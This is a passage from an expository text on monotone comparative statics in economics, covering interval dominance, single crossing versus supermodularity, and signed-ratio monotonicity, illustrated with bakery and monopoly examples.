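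Kukushkin makes the same point about games. Each player's set of strategies usually stays the same while the other players' choices vary, so the argument for quasisupermodularity does not apply, and weaker conditions are known to give increasing responses. He finds another sense in which quasisupermodularity is necessary. An objective is quasisupermodular if and only if the best choices from every sublattice move in the right direction between it and every other objective, quasisupermodular or not, that single crossing ranks above or below it.

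The theorem also does not cover some familiar changes in feasible sets. Suppose the baker replaces an oven that holds 50 items with one that holds 55. The plan (40,10) fits in the old oven and (30,25) fits in the new one, but their join, (40,25), fits in neither. The new feasible set contains the old one but is not above it in the strong set order. The same problem arises when a consumer becomes richer and the budget set expands.

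Barthel and Sabarwal (2017), in *Directional Monotone Comparative Statics*, build on earlier work by Quah to handle these cases one component at a time. When the old plan has more loaves than the new one, they allow part of the new plan's surplus of cakes to move to the old plan. Moving 5 of the 15 surplus cakes changes the old plan to (40,15) and the new plan to (30,20). The old plan now fits in the new oven, and the new plan in the old oven, as their ranking requires. They give necessary and sufficient conditions for choices to rise under this ranking. Supermodularity is enough if the objective is also concave in every direction that leaves the number of loaves unchanged. This condition assumes some of the curvature that Topkis's method did without.

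### Fewer feasible sets and the interval dominance order

Suppose there are three actions, 1, 2 and 3, with these payoffs:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low t | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| High t | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Action 3 is better than action 1 at the low t and worse at the high t, so single crossing fails. If the feasible set is {1,3}, which has a gap in the middle, the best action falls from 3 to 1 as t rises. This is the only feasible set from which the choice falls, because action 2 is best at both values of t whenever it is feasible.

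Quah and Strulovici (2009) develop this observation into a theory in *Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order*. An interval of the set of actions is a subset that contains every available action between any two of its members. For x′ > x and t′ > t, the interval dominance order requires both implications of single crossing only if x′ is at least as good at t as every action in the interval from x to x′. In the example, the pair 1 and 3 is exempt because action 2 is better than action 3 at the low t.

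If V satisfies this condition, the set of best actions from every interval rises with t. The earlier proof for a single action carries over almost unchanged. It compared an old best action a with a smaller new best action b. When the feasible set is an interval, it contains every action between b and a, so a is at least as good at t as each of them, and the condition applies to the pair. Conversely, if the condition fails for some pair x and x′, the choice from the interval between them does not rise with t. This direction needs the mild assumption that each such interval contains a best action.

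Quah and Strulovici apply the order to the question of when to stop a project. Suppose a project pays 10 now, costs 12 next year and pays 14 the year after, and the owner can abandon it before any of these dates. An impatient owner gives each year's money half the weight of the year before, and a patient owner gives it nine-tenths. The project is then worth:

| Stop after | Impatient owner | Patient owner |
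|---|---|---|
| No years | 0 | 0 |
| One year | 10 | 10 |
| Two years | 4 | −0.8 |
| Three years | 7.5 | 10.54 |

The impatient owner stops after one year and the patient owner continues for all three, but single crossing fails. The impatient owner prefers two years to none, while the patient owner prefers none to two because he gives more weight to next year's cost.

Interval dominance holds for any stream of payments. Greater patience multiplies the weight on each payment by a factor that grows with its date. Suppose the impatient owner finds continuing to some date at least as good as stopping at any time before then. Then the payments from each intermediate time to that date have a total value of at least zero to that owner. Putting proportionally more weight on the later payments can't make the total negative, so continuing is still worthwhile for the patient owner. Quah and Strulovici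 prove this in continuous time, where the objective can have many peaks and methods based on concavity fail. Their general test for two differentiable objectives is that the slope of the second is at least the slope of the first times a positive factor that never falls as x rises.

Another of their examples shows how single crossing can fail when profit has a single peak in capacity. In a version with illustrative numbers, a firm builds a plant at a cost of 0.2 per unit of capacity and sells its output at a price of 1. Production is free when demand is 10 units and costs 0.7 a unit when demand is 12. The best capacity equals demand, so it rises from 10 to 12. But single crossing fails because a capacity of 20 earns more than a capacity of 5 at the lower demand (6 against 4) and less at the higher demand (a loss of 0.4 against a profit of 0.5). A firm that can choose any capacity doesn't need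 to compare these two, since neither is the best at either level of demand.

*Comparative Statics with the Interval Dominance Order* (Quah and Strulovici, 2007) weakens quasisupermodularity in the same way for actions with several components. In its theorem, only one of the two objectives being compared needs the weaker property, but the feasible set must be an interval as well as a sublattice. Even if neither objective has this property, interval dominance prevents all components from falling at once, unless the old and new choices tie. One component can still fall while another rises, as when the baker in Kukushkin's example switches from cakes to bread.

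### Comparing two problems

The Milgrom–Shannon theorem covers every value of t, so it requires quasisupermodularity at every value. Amir and Rietzke show that comparing just two problems requires much less. Their result is the ordinal form of the earlier argument in which an objective W lay between two others.

An objective v is above an objective u in the single-crossing order if any higher action that is at least as good as a lower one under u is also at least as good under v, and any that is strictly better under u is also strictly better under v. Suppose the first problem has objective f₀ and feasible set S₀, and the second has f₁ and S₁. Suppose also that an intermediate problem has objective g and feasible set S, where g is above f₀ and below f₁ in the single-crossing order, and S is above S₀ and below S₁ in the strong set order. If g is quasisupermodular and each of the three problems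 has a best action, the set of best actions rises from the first problem to the intermediate one, and again from the intermediate one to the second. The objectives f₀ and f₁ need not be quasisupermodular.

The proof passes through g at the point where the earlier one used quasisupermodularity. If a is best in the first problem and b is best in the second, then

f₀(a) ≥ f₀(a∧b), so g(a) ≥ g(a∧b), so g(a∨b) ≥ g(b), so f₁(a∨b) ≥ f₁(b).

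The outer steps use the single-crossing order, the middle step uses the quasisupermodularity of g, and the rest of the argument is as before. One of the two single-crossing comparisons may be strict, meaning that a higher action that ties with a lower one under the lower objective is strictly better under the upper objective. In that case, every best action in the second problem is at least as high as every best action in the first.

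The objective g doesn't have to describe a decision that anyone faces. If g is f₀ or f₁ itself, only one of the two has to be quasisupermodular. This agrees with Kukushkin's result, which doesn't restrict the second objective.

Amir and Rietzke also find a necessary and sufficient condition for the best choices to rise from the first problem to the second for every pair of feasible sets ranked in the strong set order. For all a and b, f₀(a) ≥ f₀(a∧b) must imply f₁(a∨b) ≥ f₁(b), and likewise with strict inequalities. In the bakery, if extra loaves are worth baking under the first objective when there are few cakes, they must be worth baking under the second when there are many. When f₀ and f₁ are the same, the condition is quasisupermodularity, as in Milgrom and Shannon. Finding a suitable g is usually easier than checking this condition directly.

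Sometimes g is easy to find. Consider a polluting firm that chooses its output and its spending on research. One government taxes its emissions, which grow with output, and another subsidises its research. Profit with no policy can serve as g because it lies between the objectives under the tax and the subsidy. If a higher plan is better despite the tax, it is better without the tax, and if it is better with no policy, it is better with the subsidy. So if profit with no policy is quasisupermodular, the firm chooses higher output and more research under the subsidy than under the tax. This result holds even though the tax and the subsidy can each destroy quasisupermodularity. Comparing a low tax with a high one requires a different g, because profit with no policy does not lie between those two objectives.

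The earlier comparison of a monopolist with a social planner uses the planner's own objective as g. Let U(q) be the consumers' benefit from the list of outputs q, and let C(q) be the cost of producing it. The planner maximises U(q) − C(q). The price of good m is the extra benefit from one more unit of it, so the planner's gain from slightly more of good m is

P_m − (marginal cost of m).

The monopolist maximises revenue minus cost, and its gain is

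P_m + (effect on the revenue from units already sold) − (marginal cost of m).

For this comparison, the middle term must never be positive, which puts the planner's objective above the monopolist's in the single-crossing order. The planner's objective must also be supermodular, so that it can serve as g.

Suppose there are two goods, with prices 10 − q₁ − 0.2q₂ and 10 − q₂ − 0.2q₁, and the cost is 3.7(q₁ + q₂) − 0.3q₁q₂. Consumers treat the goods as substitutes, but making more of one lowers the marginal cost of the other. For the planner, the cost saving is the larger effect, and an extra unit of one good raises the value of an extra unit of the other by 0.1. For the monopolist, an extra unit of one good also lowers the revenue from the other, and the net effect is to lower the value of an extra unit of the other by 0.1. The monopolist's objective is therefore not supermodular. It is not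 quasisupermodular either, because the gain from more of one good can change from positive to negative as the other increases. The theorem still applies, and the planner produces 7 units of each good while the monopolist produces 3.

The two conditions can conflict. Amir and Rietzke point out that the planner's objective is supermodular if the goods are complements in demand and cheaper to make together. But if more of good 1 raises the price of good 2, a monopolist that sells good 2 and almost none of good 1 would increase the revenue on the units it already sells by selling more of good 1, which violates the first condition. The result applies best where the complementarity comes from costs, as in the example, or where outputs are not close to zero.

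### Doing without the lattice or the order

Some sets of actions are not lattices. Che, Kim and Kojima (2026), in *Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices*, give the example of the six points (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (2,1), (1,2) and (3,3). Both (2,1) and (1,2) are above (1,0) and (0,1), and neither is above the other, so (1,0) and (0,1) have no join.

Lotteries raise the same difficulty, which matters for anyone who randomises. Suppose the outcomes are the four corners of a square, and rank lotteries by first-order stochastic dominance. A higher lottery then gives every upper set of outcomes at least as much probability. Lottery A gives (0,0) and (1,1) equal chances, and lottery B gives (1,0) and (0,1) equal chances. An even chance of (0,0) or (1,0) is below both A and B, and so is an even chance of (0,0) or (0,1). No other lottery below both A and B is higher than either of these, so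 A and B have no greatest lower bound.

Che and colleagues replace the lattice with a pseudo lattice, in which any two elements must have at least one minimal upper bound and one maximal lower bound, but may have several of each. Any closed and bounded set of lists of numbers qualifies if it has a greatest and a least element, as the six points above do. With suitably generalised versions of quasisupermodularity and the strong set order, they recover a necessary and sufficient condition for monotone choice. The lattice in Milgrom and Shannon's theorem is therefore convenient but not essential, though without it, statements about "the" join become statements about a set of minimal upper bounds.

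We can go further and start with no order on the actions. Suppose a commuter can walk, at 12 minutes a kilometre; cycle, at 4 minutes a kilometre plus 5 minutes to fetch the bicycle; or take a train, at 1 minute a kilometre plus a 20-minute wait. These options have no obvious order. A commuter who minimises travel time walks up to 0.625 kilometres, cycles from there to 5 kilometres and takes the train for longer journeys. If we rank the options by speed once under way, the choice rises with distance.

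Kartik, Lee and Rappoport (2019), in *Single-Crossing Differences on Distributions*, determine when such a ranking exists. Their condition is that, for every pair of actions, the sign of the payoff difference moves in only one direction, either up or down, as t rises. The commuter's options satisfy this because the difference in travel time between any two of them is a linear function of distance. If no two actions tie at every t, the condition is necessary and sufficient for there to be an order under which the best choice from every set of actions rises with t. In that order, one action ranks above another if it is worse at low t and better at high t. If one action beat another at short and long distances but lost at middling ones, no order would work, because the best choice between the two would switch from one to the other and back as distance rose.

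This result does not assume quasisupermodularity. Kartik and colleagues require choices to rise only with t and not with the feasible set, so the argument that quasisupermodularity is necessary no longer applies. Also, for any feasible set, the actions that are best at some value of t form a chain under their order, and quasisupermodularity always holds on a chain. A commuter might also have a slow bus with a long wait, which never beats the train. The order may not rank the bus against the train, but nobody would take the bus at any distance.

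## Why supermodularity is symmetric and single crossing is not

A parameter in one problem is often a choice in another. One baker's lease fixes the opening hours, so he chooses only what to bake, while another has already decided what to bake and chooses the hours. Checking once that the objective has increasing differences covers both problems, but single crossing has to be checked separately for each.

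### The same inequality in two directions

Recall that increasing differences is equivalent to this inequality, for all x′ > x and t′ > t:

V(x′,t′) + V(x,t) ≥ V(x′,t) + V(x,t′).

The left side adds the payoffs where x and t are both high or both low, and the right side adds the two mixed cases. Exchanging the roles of x and t only swaps the two terms on the right, so the inequality treats them alike. We can therefore also rearrange it as

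V(x′,t′) − V(x′,t) ≥ V(x,t′) − V(x,t),

which means that the gain from a higher t never falls as x rises. By Topkis's theorem with the roles exchanged, if t became the choice and x were given, the set of best values of t would rise with x.

In the earlier bakery example, increasing the number of visitors from 45 to 70 raised the gain from the larger batch from −5 to 40. The gain from the extra visitors, calculated from the same four profits, rises from 0 with 40 loaves to 45 with 60 loaves. Both gains grow by 45. A baker who could choose the number of visitors would be indifferent between 45 and 70 when baking 40 loaves, but would prefer 70 when baking 60.

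For a smooth objective, the symmetry is the fact that V_xt = V_tx. Sarver shows that each of three conditions is then equivalent to increasing differences: V_x never falls as t rises, V_t never falls as x rises, and V_xt is never negative. The second is useful when the objective is smooth in t but not in x. Suppose a firm sells x units at a market price p, with profit px − C(x), and C jumps whenever the firm has to open another plant. Profit has no slope in x at the jumps, but its slope in p is x, which rises with x. Profit therefore has increasing differences for any C.

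The condition also applies when someone chooses x and t together. Topkis's theorem then requires the objective to be supermodular in the pair (x,t), which is the inequality we already have when x and t are numbers. If a government introduces a subsidy on each unit of x, the best x and the best t both rise or stay the same, although the subsidy has no direct effect on t.

Increasing differences between two lists of numbers is still symmetric, as the two equivalent forms in *Existence and Uniqueness Theorem of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium* (2025) show. But Topkis's theorem also requires the components of the chosen list to be complements to one another, and it doesn't require this of the given list. The earlier term −100·t₁t₂ did not matter while t₁ and t₂ were parameters, but it makes them substitutes when they are chosen, so one may fall as x rises. Yildiz's assumption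 of joint supermodularity covers the original problem, the exchanged problem and the joint one, though it is stronger than necessary when t is fixed.

### A counterexample for single crossing

Suppose a baker can bake bread (x = 1) or sell only cakes (x = 0), and the shop can open in the morning (t = 0) or in the evening (t = 1). The profits V(x,t) are:

| | Morning (t = 0) | Evening (t = 1) |
|---|---|---|
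| No bread (x = 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Bread (x = 1) | 10 | 2 |

If the lease fixes the hours, the baker bakes bread in either case, because bread adds 10 in the morning and 1 in the evening. Both gains are positive, so single crossing in (x;t) holds.

Now suppose the baker chooses the hours. Opening in the evening is better by 1 without bread and worse by 8 with bread. The best t therefore falls from 1 to 0 as x rises from 0 to 1, so single crossing in (t;x) fails. Supermodularity fails as well, because V(1,1) + V(0,0) = 2 is less than V(1,0) + V(0,1) = 11.

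To check single crossing in (x;t) on a graph, we draw one curve for each action and put t on the horizontal axis. In the example, the bread curve falls from 10 to 2 and the no-bread curve rises from 0 to 1, so they never cross. Sarver warns against confusing this with single crossing in (t;x), which means that the curve for a high t, drawn against x, crosses the curve for a low t once from below. In the example, with x on the horizontal axis, the evening curve crosses the morning curve from above.

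Single crossing in (x;t) does not guarantee that joint choices of x and t rise with the feasible set either. Suppose the baker chooses both the product and the hours but at first has no bread oven. The best plan is to sell cakes in the evening, for a profit of 1. After the baker buys an oven, all four plans are feasible, and the best is to sell bread in the morning, for a profit of 10 before the cost of the oven. The new feasible set is above the old one in the strong set order, yet t falls from evening to morning.

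The Milgrom–Shannon theorem does not apply here because V is not quasisupermodular in the pair (x,t). When x and t are single numbers, quasisupermodularity is equivalent to single crossing in both (x;t) and (t;x). If one point is higher in x and the other is higher in t, comparing the first with their meet gives single crossing in (x;t), and comparing the second with the meet gives single crossing in (t;x). If one point is at least as high as the other in both components, the condition holds automatically. The ordinal theory therefore has a symmetric condition, but checking it takes two tests, while checking supermodularity takes one.

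### Comparisons at a fixed t

Increasing differences is one inequality among four numbers, so we can rearrange its terms to swap the roles of the action and t. Single crossing only compares payoffs from two actions at the same t, whereas someone choosing t has to compare payoffs at t and t′.

This also explains which terms can be added to the payoff without breaking each condition. *Comparative risk attitude and the aggregation of single-crossing* (2025) defines single crossing through the difference U(y,·) − U(x,·) between the payoffs from two actions, so any term that depends only on the parameter cancels.

 

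In the bakery, a licence fee of 3 for evening opening lowers both evening profits by 3, but bread still adds 10 to profit in the morning and 1 in the evening. The fee would matter a good deal to a baker choosing the hours.

A term that depends only on x does not cancel. If flour and labour for the bread cost a further 5, the gain from bread becomes 5 in the morning and −4 in the evening. The baker then bakes bread only in the morning, so single crossing in (x;t) fails. In the definition from *Comparative risk attitude and the aggregation of single-crossing*, the extra cost lowers the whole difference, which can push part of it below zero.

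Neither the fee nor the charge affects supermodularity, because each appears once on each side of the four-number inequality and so cancels. The shortfall in the example is 9 with or without them.

| Condition | Adding a function of t | Adding a function of x |
|---|---|---|
| Single crossing in (x;t) | No effect | Can break it |
| Single crossing in (t;x) | Can break it | No effect |
| Quasisupermodularity in (x,t) | Can break it | Can break it |
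| Supermodularity in (x,t) | No effect | No effect |

Rescaling also requires care. Sarver considers a firm that sells q units to each of N identical customers, with profit NqP(q) − C(Nq). To find how the best q moves with N, Sarver divides profit by N, which doesn't change the best q because N is fixed. If C is concave, profit per customer has increasing differences in q and N, so the best q rises or stays the same as N grows. But dividing by N changes how profits at different values of N compare, so the result does not carry over to a firm that chooses N.

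Suppose loaves cost 1 each, and a customer pays 3 for one loaf or 3.50 for a bag of four. Profit per customer is 2 with one loaf and −0.50 with four, so one loaf is best whatever N is. But the best N falls as q rises, because a baker committed to single loaves wants as many customers as possible and a baker committed to bags wants as few as possible. A rescaling that is the same at every t, such as taking the logarithm of a positive profit, does not cause this problem. If the logarithm has increasing differences, the original objective satisfies single crossing in both directions.

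### Behaviour, size and direction

The symmetry belongs to the condition on V and not to the behaviour that someone might observe. Suppose a bakery can employ one, two or three bakers, and its new oven is faster than the old one but leaves less room to work:

| | One baker | Two bakers | Three bakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old oven | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| New oven | 6 | 8 | 0 |

The best number of bakers rises from one to two when the new oven replaces the old one, and single crossing in staff and ovens holds for every pair of staffing levels. But the new oven is better with two bakers and the old oven is better with three, so the best oven goes from new to old as staff rises. Someone who watched bakeries choose their staff would never see three bakers, so they would have no evidence about that column.

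Data in which two choices move together are even harder to interpret. *Structural models of complementary choices* gives the example of detergent and fabric softener. If demand for the two is positively correlated, they may be complements, or some unobserved factor may raise demand for both. *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design* studies the same problem in firms, using a model in which the costs and returns of each management practice vary in ways the researcher cannot observe.

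Complements can also fail to move together. *Optimal Adoption of Complementary Technologies* (2000) shows that a firm may upgrade two extremely complementary inputs at different dates if each upgrade has a fixed cost. This is consistent with Topkis's theorem, which compares the best plans under two parameter values, because a plan can include different dates for different upgrades.

Even when V is supermodular, the two responses can differ in size. Under the assumptions of the calculus method, the best x changes with t at the rate −V_xt/V_xx, and the best t changes with x at the rate −V_xt/V_tt. Both rates contain V_xt, but their denominators can differ. If V = xt − x²/2 − 2t², the best x is t and the best t is x/4. If we drop −2t², the best x is still t, but the best t stays at the highest available value for every positive x.

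The sizes do match when someone chooses both x and t and is paid for each. Suppose that in the first version they receive an extra α per unit of x and β per unit of t. The best choices are then x = (4α + β)/3 and t = (α + β)/3, so raising the payment for either variable by 1 raises the other variable by 1/3. For any smooth objective V with a strictly concave peak in the interior, both effects equal V_xt/(V_xx·V_tt − V_xt²).

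All of this assumes that one objective governs both choices. If customs officers choose the number of patrols and smugglers choose the number of trips, more trips make patrols more worthwhile, but more patrols make trips less worthwhile. These effects can have opposite signs because the two groups maximise different things. *Strategic complementarity in games* (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024) accordingly defines a supermodular game by a separate condition on each player's payoff.

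Supermodularity also depends on the order of each variable. Replacing t with −t reverses the four-number inequality and turns complements into substitutes. Reversing both x and t changes nothing, because it only swaps the two terms on each side. In the opening-hours example, ranking morning above evening makes the gain from bread rise from 1 to 10, so the objective becomes supermodular. One reversal is always enough to make a two-by-two table supermodular, but it is not always enough for a larger one. If the gains from bread at three successive opening times were 10, 1 and 5, they would satisfy single crossing in (x;t), but the objective would not be supermodular under either order of t because the gains would not rise steadily in either direction.

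Vives and Vravosinos use a reversal to analyse two competing firms that each choose how much to produce. When one firm produces more, the other gains less from raising its own output, so the outputs are substitutes. Measuring one firm's strategy as the negative of its output turns the game into one of complements. They add that most games have complementarities in this sense if the modeller may choose the order after finding the equilibria, though this has little practical use.

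## Added costs and expected utility: which condition survives a sum

In the opening-hours example, adding a cost of baking bread broke single crossing in (x;t) but not supermodularity. Many objectives are sums like this, since a firm subtracts costs from revenue and someone facing uncertainty adds up payoffs across states, weighted by their probabilities. The sign of a sum depends on the sizes of its terms, so single crossing can hold for every term but fail for the total.

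### A cost per unit

A firm that earns revenue V(x,t) from x units of an input and pays a price p per unit makes a profit of V(x,t) − px. If V has increasing differences, so does profit, because the cost px does not depend on t. But subtracting the cost can break single crossing. If the earlier gains of −5, 40 and 3 at successive values of t come from baking 60 loaves instead of 40, a tax of 0.50 a loaf lowers each gain by 10, to −15, 30 and −7. Single crossing then fails because the gain turns negative after being positive.

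Sarver proves that V(x,t) − px satisfies single crossing for every price p if and only if V has increasing differences. One direction follows from the previous paragraph, since increasing differences implies single crossing. For the other, suppose V does not have increasing differences. Then for some x′ > x and t′ > t,

V(x′,t′) − V(x,t′) < V(x′,t) − V(x,t).

Dividing both sides by x′ − x gives the gain per unit at t and at t′. If a price p lies strictly between these two gains, x′ is strictly better than x at t but strictly worse at t′, so single crossing fails. In the bakery, the gain per extra loaf falls from 2 to 0.15 between the last two values of t, so any per-loaf tax between those amounts breaks single crossing.

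The theorem allows negative prices, which are subsidies. If V never falls as x rises, nonnegative prices are enough, because the price chosen in the proof then lies between two nonnegative numbers.

Single crossing is necessary if the best action must rise with t for every feasible set. Sarver combines the two results to show that the best x rises with t for every feasible set and every price if and only if V has increasing differences. The ordinal theory is therefore no more general than the cardinal one for a firm that might face any input price. If the modeller knows the price, profit at that price may satisfy single crossing even though revenue lacks increasing differences.

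The same argument applies among the components of an action. Moving from a∧b to a adds the same items as moving from b to a∨b, so at given prices the two moves cost the same. If V is not supermodular, then for some a and b the second move raises V by less than the first. Some prices then make the first move worthwhile but not the second, which violates quasisupermodularity. So V minus a linear cost is quasisupermodular at all prices only if V is supermodular. This is why a charge of 0.5 per item made quasisupermodularity fail in the earlier example with the square root of the number of loaves and cakes.

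Subtracting a cost can destroy single crossing even when the logarithm of revenue has increasing differences. Suppose a firm sells x units at a price of 10 − t, where t is below 10. The logarithm of its revenue, log(10 − t) + log x, has increasing differences, so revenue satisfies single crossing. But if each unit costs 5, the firm wants to produce as much as possible when t is below 5 and as little as possible when t is above 5. Taking the logarithm of profit would be a legitimate rescaling, but subtracting cost from the logarithm of revenue gives a different objective.

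### Averaging over states

Now suppose the payoff also depends on a state s that the decision maker does not know when choosing x. If state s has probability π(s) and the payoff is u(x,s,t), expected utility is

V(x,t) = Σ π(s)u(x,s,t),

where the sum runs over all states. The expected gain from a higher action is the same weighted sum of the gains in each state. If the gain in every state never falls as t rises, neither does the expected gain, so V inherits increasing differences. It inherits supermodularity among the components of x in the same way.

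Single crossing does not carry over. Suppose there are two equally likely states, and the gains from a higher action are:

| | Low t | High t |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | −1 | −3 |
| State 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | −1 |

The gain is negative at both values of t in state 1 and positive at both in state 2, so single crossing holds in each state. But the average gain turns from positive to negative as t rises, so someone who doesn't know the state switches to the lower action, while someone who knows it makes the same choice at both values of t.

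Quasisupermodularity fails to carry over for the same reason. Let the higher action be baking bread, and let low t mean making no cakes and high t mean making them. Suppose also that cakes without bread earn 5 in either state. Adding cakes then raises the payoff in both states, with or without bread, and adding bread raises it only in state 2, so the payoff in each state is quasisupermodular. The expected payoff is not, because adding bread raises it by 0.5 without cakes but lowers it by 1 with them.

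These failures matter in applications because few decision makers are indifferent to risk. In *Aggregating the single crossing property*, Quah and Strulovici (2012) consider someone whose utility is a function of money. If the monetary payoff has increasing differences, the utility of that payoff satisfies single crossing in each state, because the person always prefers more money. But the utility usually has increasing differences only if it is linear in money.

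For example, suppose a firm must decide how much to produce before it learns the market price, which will be 3 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. The owner values each unit of profit at 1 up to a total of 30, and at 0.1 beyond that. When the cost per unit falls from 2 to 1.5, the owner's gains from producing 30 units instead of 20 change as follows:

| | Unit cost 2 | Unit cost 1.5 |
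|---|---|---|
| Price is 3 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Price is 1 | −10 | −5 |
| Expected gain | 2 | −1.1 |

The best output falls from 30 to 20 even though production has become cheaper. At the lower cost, 20 units are enough to earn 30 if the price is high, and producing more would mainly increase the loss if the price is low.

### Signed-ratio monotonicity

Quah and Strulovici found the exact condition under which weighted sums keep single crossing. Let g(t) and h(t) be the gains from a higher action in two states, each satisfying single crossing. They satisfy signed-ratio monotonicity if, whenever g(t) < 0 < h(t) and t′ > t,

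−g(t)/h(t) ≥ −g(t′)/h(t′),

and the same holds with g and h exchanged. In words, when the higher action loses in one state and gains in the other, the ratio of the loss to the gain must not rise with t. In the two-state example it rises from 1/2 to 3. In the firm's example, where t rises as cost falls, it rises from 1 to 3.33.

The theorem is that every sum of g and h with nonnegative weights satisfies single crossing if and only if the two functions satisfy signed-ratio monotonicity. To see why the condition is necessary, suppose the ratio rises between t and t′. Then for any weight w strictly between its two values, g + wh is positive at t and negative at t′, which violates single crossing. In the two-state example, these are the weights between 1/2 and 3, which correspond to probabilities of state 2 between 1/3 and 3/4.

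For sufficiency, suppose g + wh is at least zero at t. If neither g nor h is negative at t, neither is negative at t′, by single crossing, and so the sum is not negative there either. If g is negative at t, then h must be positive, and

w ≥ −g(t)/h(t) ≥ −g(t′)/h(t′).

Since h is still positive at t′, this rearranges to g(t′) + wh(t′) ≥ 0. The same steps work if h is the negative function. If the sum is strictly positive at t, it is also strictly positive at t′.

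With more than two states, it is enough that every pair of gains satisfies the condition. Quah and Strulovici prove this in *Aggregating the single crossing property* (2010), an earlier version of their 2012 paper, by splitting the positive terms. For example, if the weighted gains at t are −2, −3 and 6, we can split the 6 into 2 and 4 and pair them with −2 and −3. Each pair sums to at least zero at t and, by the two-state result, at every higher t. The total is therefore also at least zero at every higher t. The 2012 paper extends the theorem to integrals over a continuum of states.

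Two gains that both rise with t always satisfy the condition, because when one is negative and the other positive, the loss shrinks as the gain grows. Gains that don't both rise can also satisfy it, as t² + 1 and t³ do even though t² + 1 falls when t is negative. The condition is not transitive, so it has to be checked for every pair. For example, t² + 1 satisfies it with both t³ and e^(−t), but t³ and e^(−t) do not satisfy it together.

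The theorem about linear costs is a special case. A cost per unit adds a negative constant to the gain h(t), and signed-ratio monotonicity between that constant and h requires that h never fall where it is positive. A subsidy per unit adds a positive constant, which requires that h never fall where it is negative. Since single crossing prevents h from falling from zero to a negative number, h can never fall, so the objective has increasing differences.

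Quah and Strulovici use their theorem to find when a monopolist facing uncertain demand produces more as its costs fall. They make three main assumptions:

- Cost rises with output, and a higher t lowers both total cost and the cost of any increase in output.
- The price falls with output. In states with higher demand, it is higher and falls by a smaller proportion for the same increase in output.
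- The owner's absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′, falls or stays the same as profit rises.

Absolute risk aversion measures reluctance to take a gamble of a fixed size. The third assumption rules out an owner like the one in the numerical example, who suddenly becomes more cautious when profit reaches 30. This assumption matters because a fall in cost makes the firm richer as well as making output more profitable. The result does not require the owner to be risk-averse or profit to be concave in output. It includes Sandmo's 1971 result on firms that take the market price as given.

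### The link with comparative risk aversion

Signed-ratio monotonicity also describes what it means for one person to be more risk-averse than another. By the standard definition, Bob is at least as risk-averse as Ann if Bob prefers a certain outcome to a lottery whenever Ann does, and likewise for strict preference. In *Comparative risk attitude and the aggregation of single-crossing*, Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer consider a family of utility functions U(y,t) over a finite set of outcomes y. They prove that people with higher t are more risk-averse in this sense if and only if two conditions hold:

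1. For any two outcomes x and y, the difference U(y,t) − U(x,t) satisfies single crossing in t.
2. For each outcome y, the differences U(y,t) − U(x,t) between y and the other outcomes satisfy signed-ratio monotonicity.

Since the first condition applies to x and y in either order, it means that everyone ranks the certain outcomes in the same way.

The proof is short. A person prefers y for certain to a lottery that gives each outcome x with probability p(x) when

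Σ p(x)[U(y,t) − U(x,t)] ≥ 0.

Risk aversion rises with t exactly when this sum satisfies single crossing for every y and every lottery. The aggregation theorem turns that requirement into the two conditions.

Suppose Ann's utility equals her wealth and Bob's is the square root of his wealth. Compare 50 for certain with a lottery between 0 and 100. Ann's utility from 50 is 50 above her utility from 0 and 50 below her utility from 100, so the ratio of the second gap to the first is 1. Bob's gaps are 7.07 and 2.93, so his ratio is 0.41. Ann accepts the lottery if the chance of winning 100 is above 50 per cent, while Bob needs a chance above about 71 per cent.

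### Beliefs that move towards higher states

So far t has changed the payoffs while the probabilities stayed fixed. Now suppose t changes only the probabilities, as when a baker hears a forecast of the number of visitors. Expected utility is then

V(x,t) = Σ u(x,s)π_t(s),

where π_t(s) is the probability of state s at parameter t. For a given pair of actions x′ > x, let g(s) = u(x′,s) − u(x,s) be the gain in state s.

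If u is supermodular in (x,s), with x a single number, g never falls as s rises. With states numbered from 1 to n, we can write the expected gain as

g(1) + [g(2) − g(1)]·P_t(s ≥ 2) + … + [g(n) − g(n−1)]·P_t(s ≥ n),

where P_t(s ≥ k) is the probability that the state is at least k. None of the terms in square brackets is negative. If beliefs rise by first-order stochastic dominance, none of the probabilities falls, so the expected gain doesn't fall either. V is therefore supermodular in (x,t).

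Dominance is also necessary if V must be supermodular for every supermodular u. Suppose x can be 0 or 1, and u(x,s) is x when s is at least k and zero otherwise. This payoff is supermodular, and the expected gain from choosing 1 is P_t(s ≥ k). V is supermodular for every k only if none of these probabilities falls as t rises, which is first-order dominance.

The requirement is no weaker if V only has to satisfy single crossing. Suppose P_t(s ≥ k) falls from 0.6 to 0.4 as t rises. Subtracting a cost of 0.5x from the payoff leaves it supermodular, but the expected gain from raising x by 1 falls from 0.1 to −0.1, so V violates single crossing.

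The baker who sells each loaf for 3 and bakes it for 1 has a supermodular payoff. An extra loaf beyond the first x sells only if there are more than x visitors, so it is worth baking if the probability of more than x visitors is at least 1/3. Suppose the town will have either 45 or 70 visitors. If the chance of 70 is 30 per cent, each loaf beyond 45 loses 0.10 on average, so the baker makes 45. If the chance is 40 per cent, each loaf from the 46th to the 70th gains 0.20 on average, so the baker makes 70. Any shift in beliefs that satisfies dominance moves the baker's choice in the same direction, however many states there are.

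Sarver applies the result to a monopolist that chooses output after receiving a signal about demand. If a higher state adds the same amount to the price at every output, it raises the gain from producing more. Output therefore rises with the signal if beliefs after a higher signal dominate those after a lower one.

### Single crossing needs a stronger shift

Dominance is not enough when u satisfies only single crossing. Suppose the gains from a higher action in three successive states are −1, 4 and 1. They change sign once, from negative to positive. Let beliefs change as follows:

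| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the higher action | −1 | 4 | 1 | |
| Probability at low t | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Probability at high t | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

The new beliefs dominate the old ones, because the probability of state 2 or 3 stays at 0.4 and the probability of state 3 rises from 0 to 0.4. But the shift moves probability from state 2, where the gain from the higher action is 4, to state 3, where it is 1. The expected gain no longer makes up for the expected loss in state 1, so the lower action becomes better.

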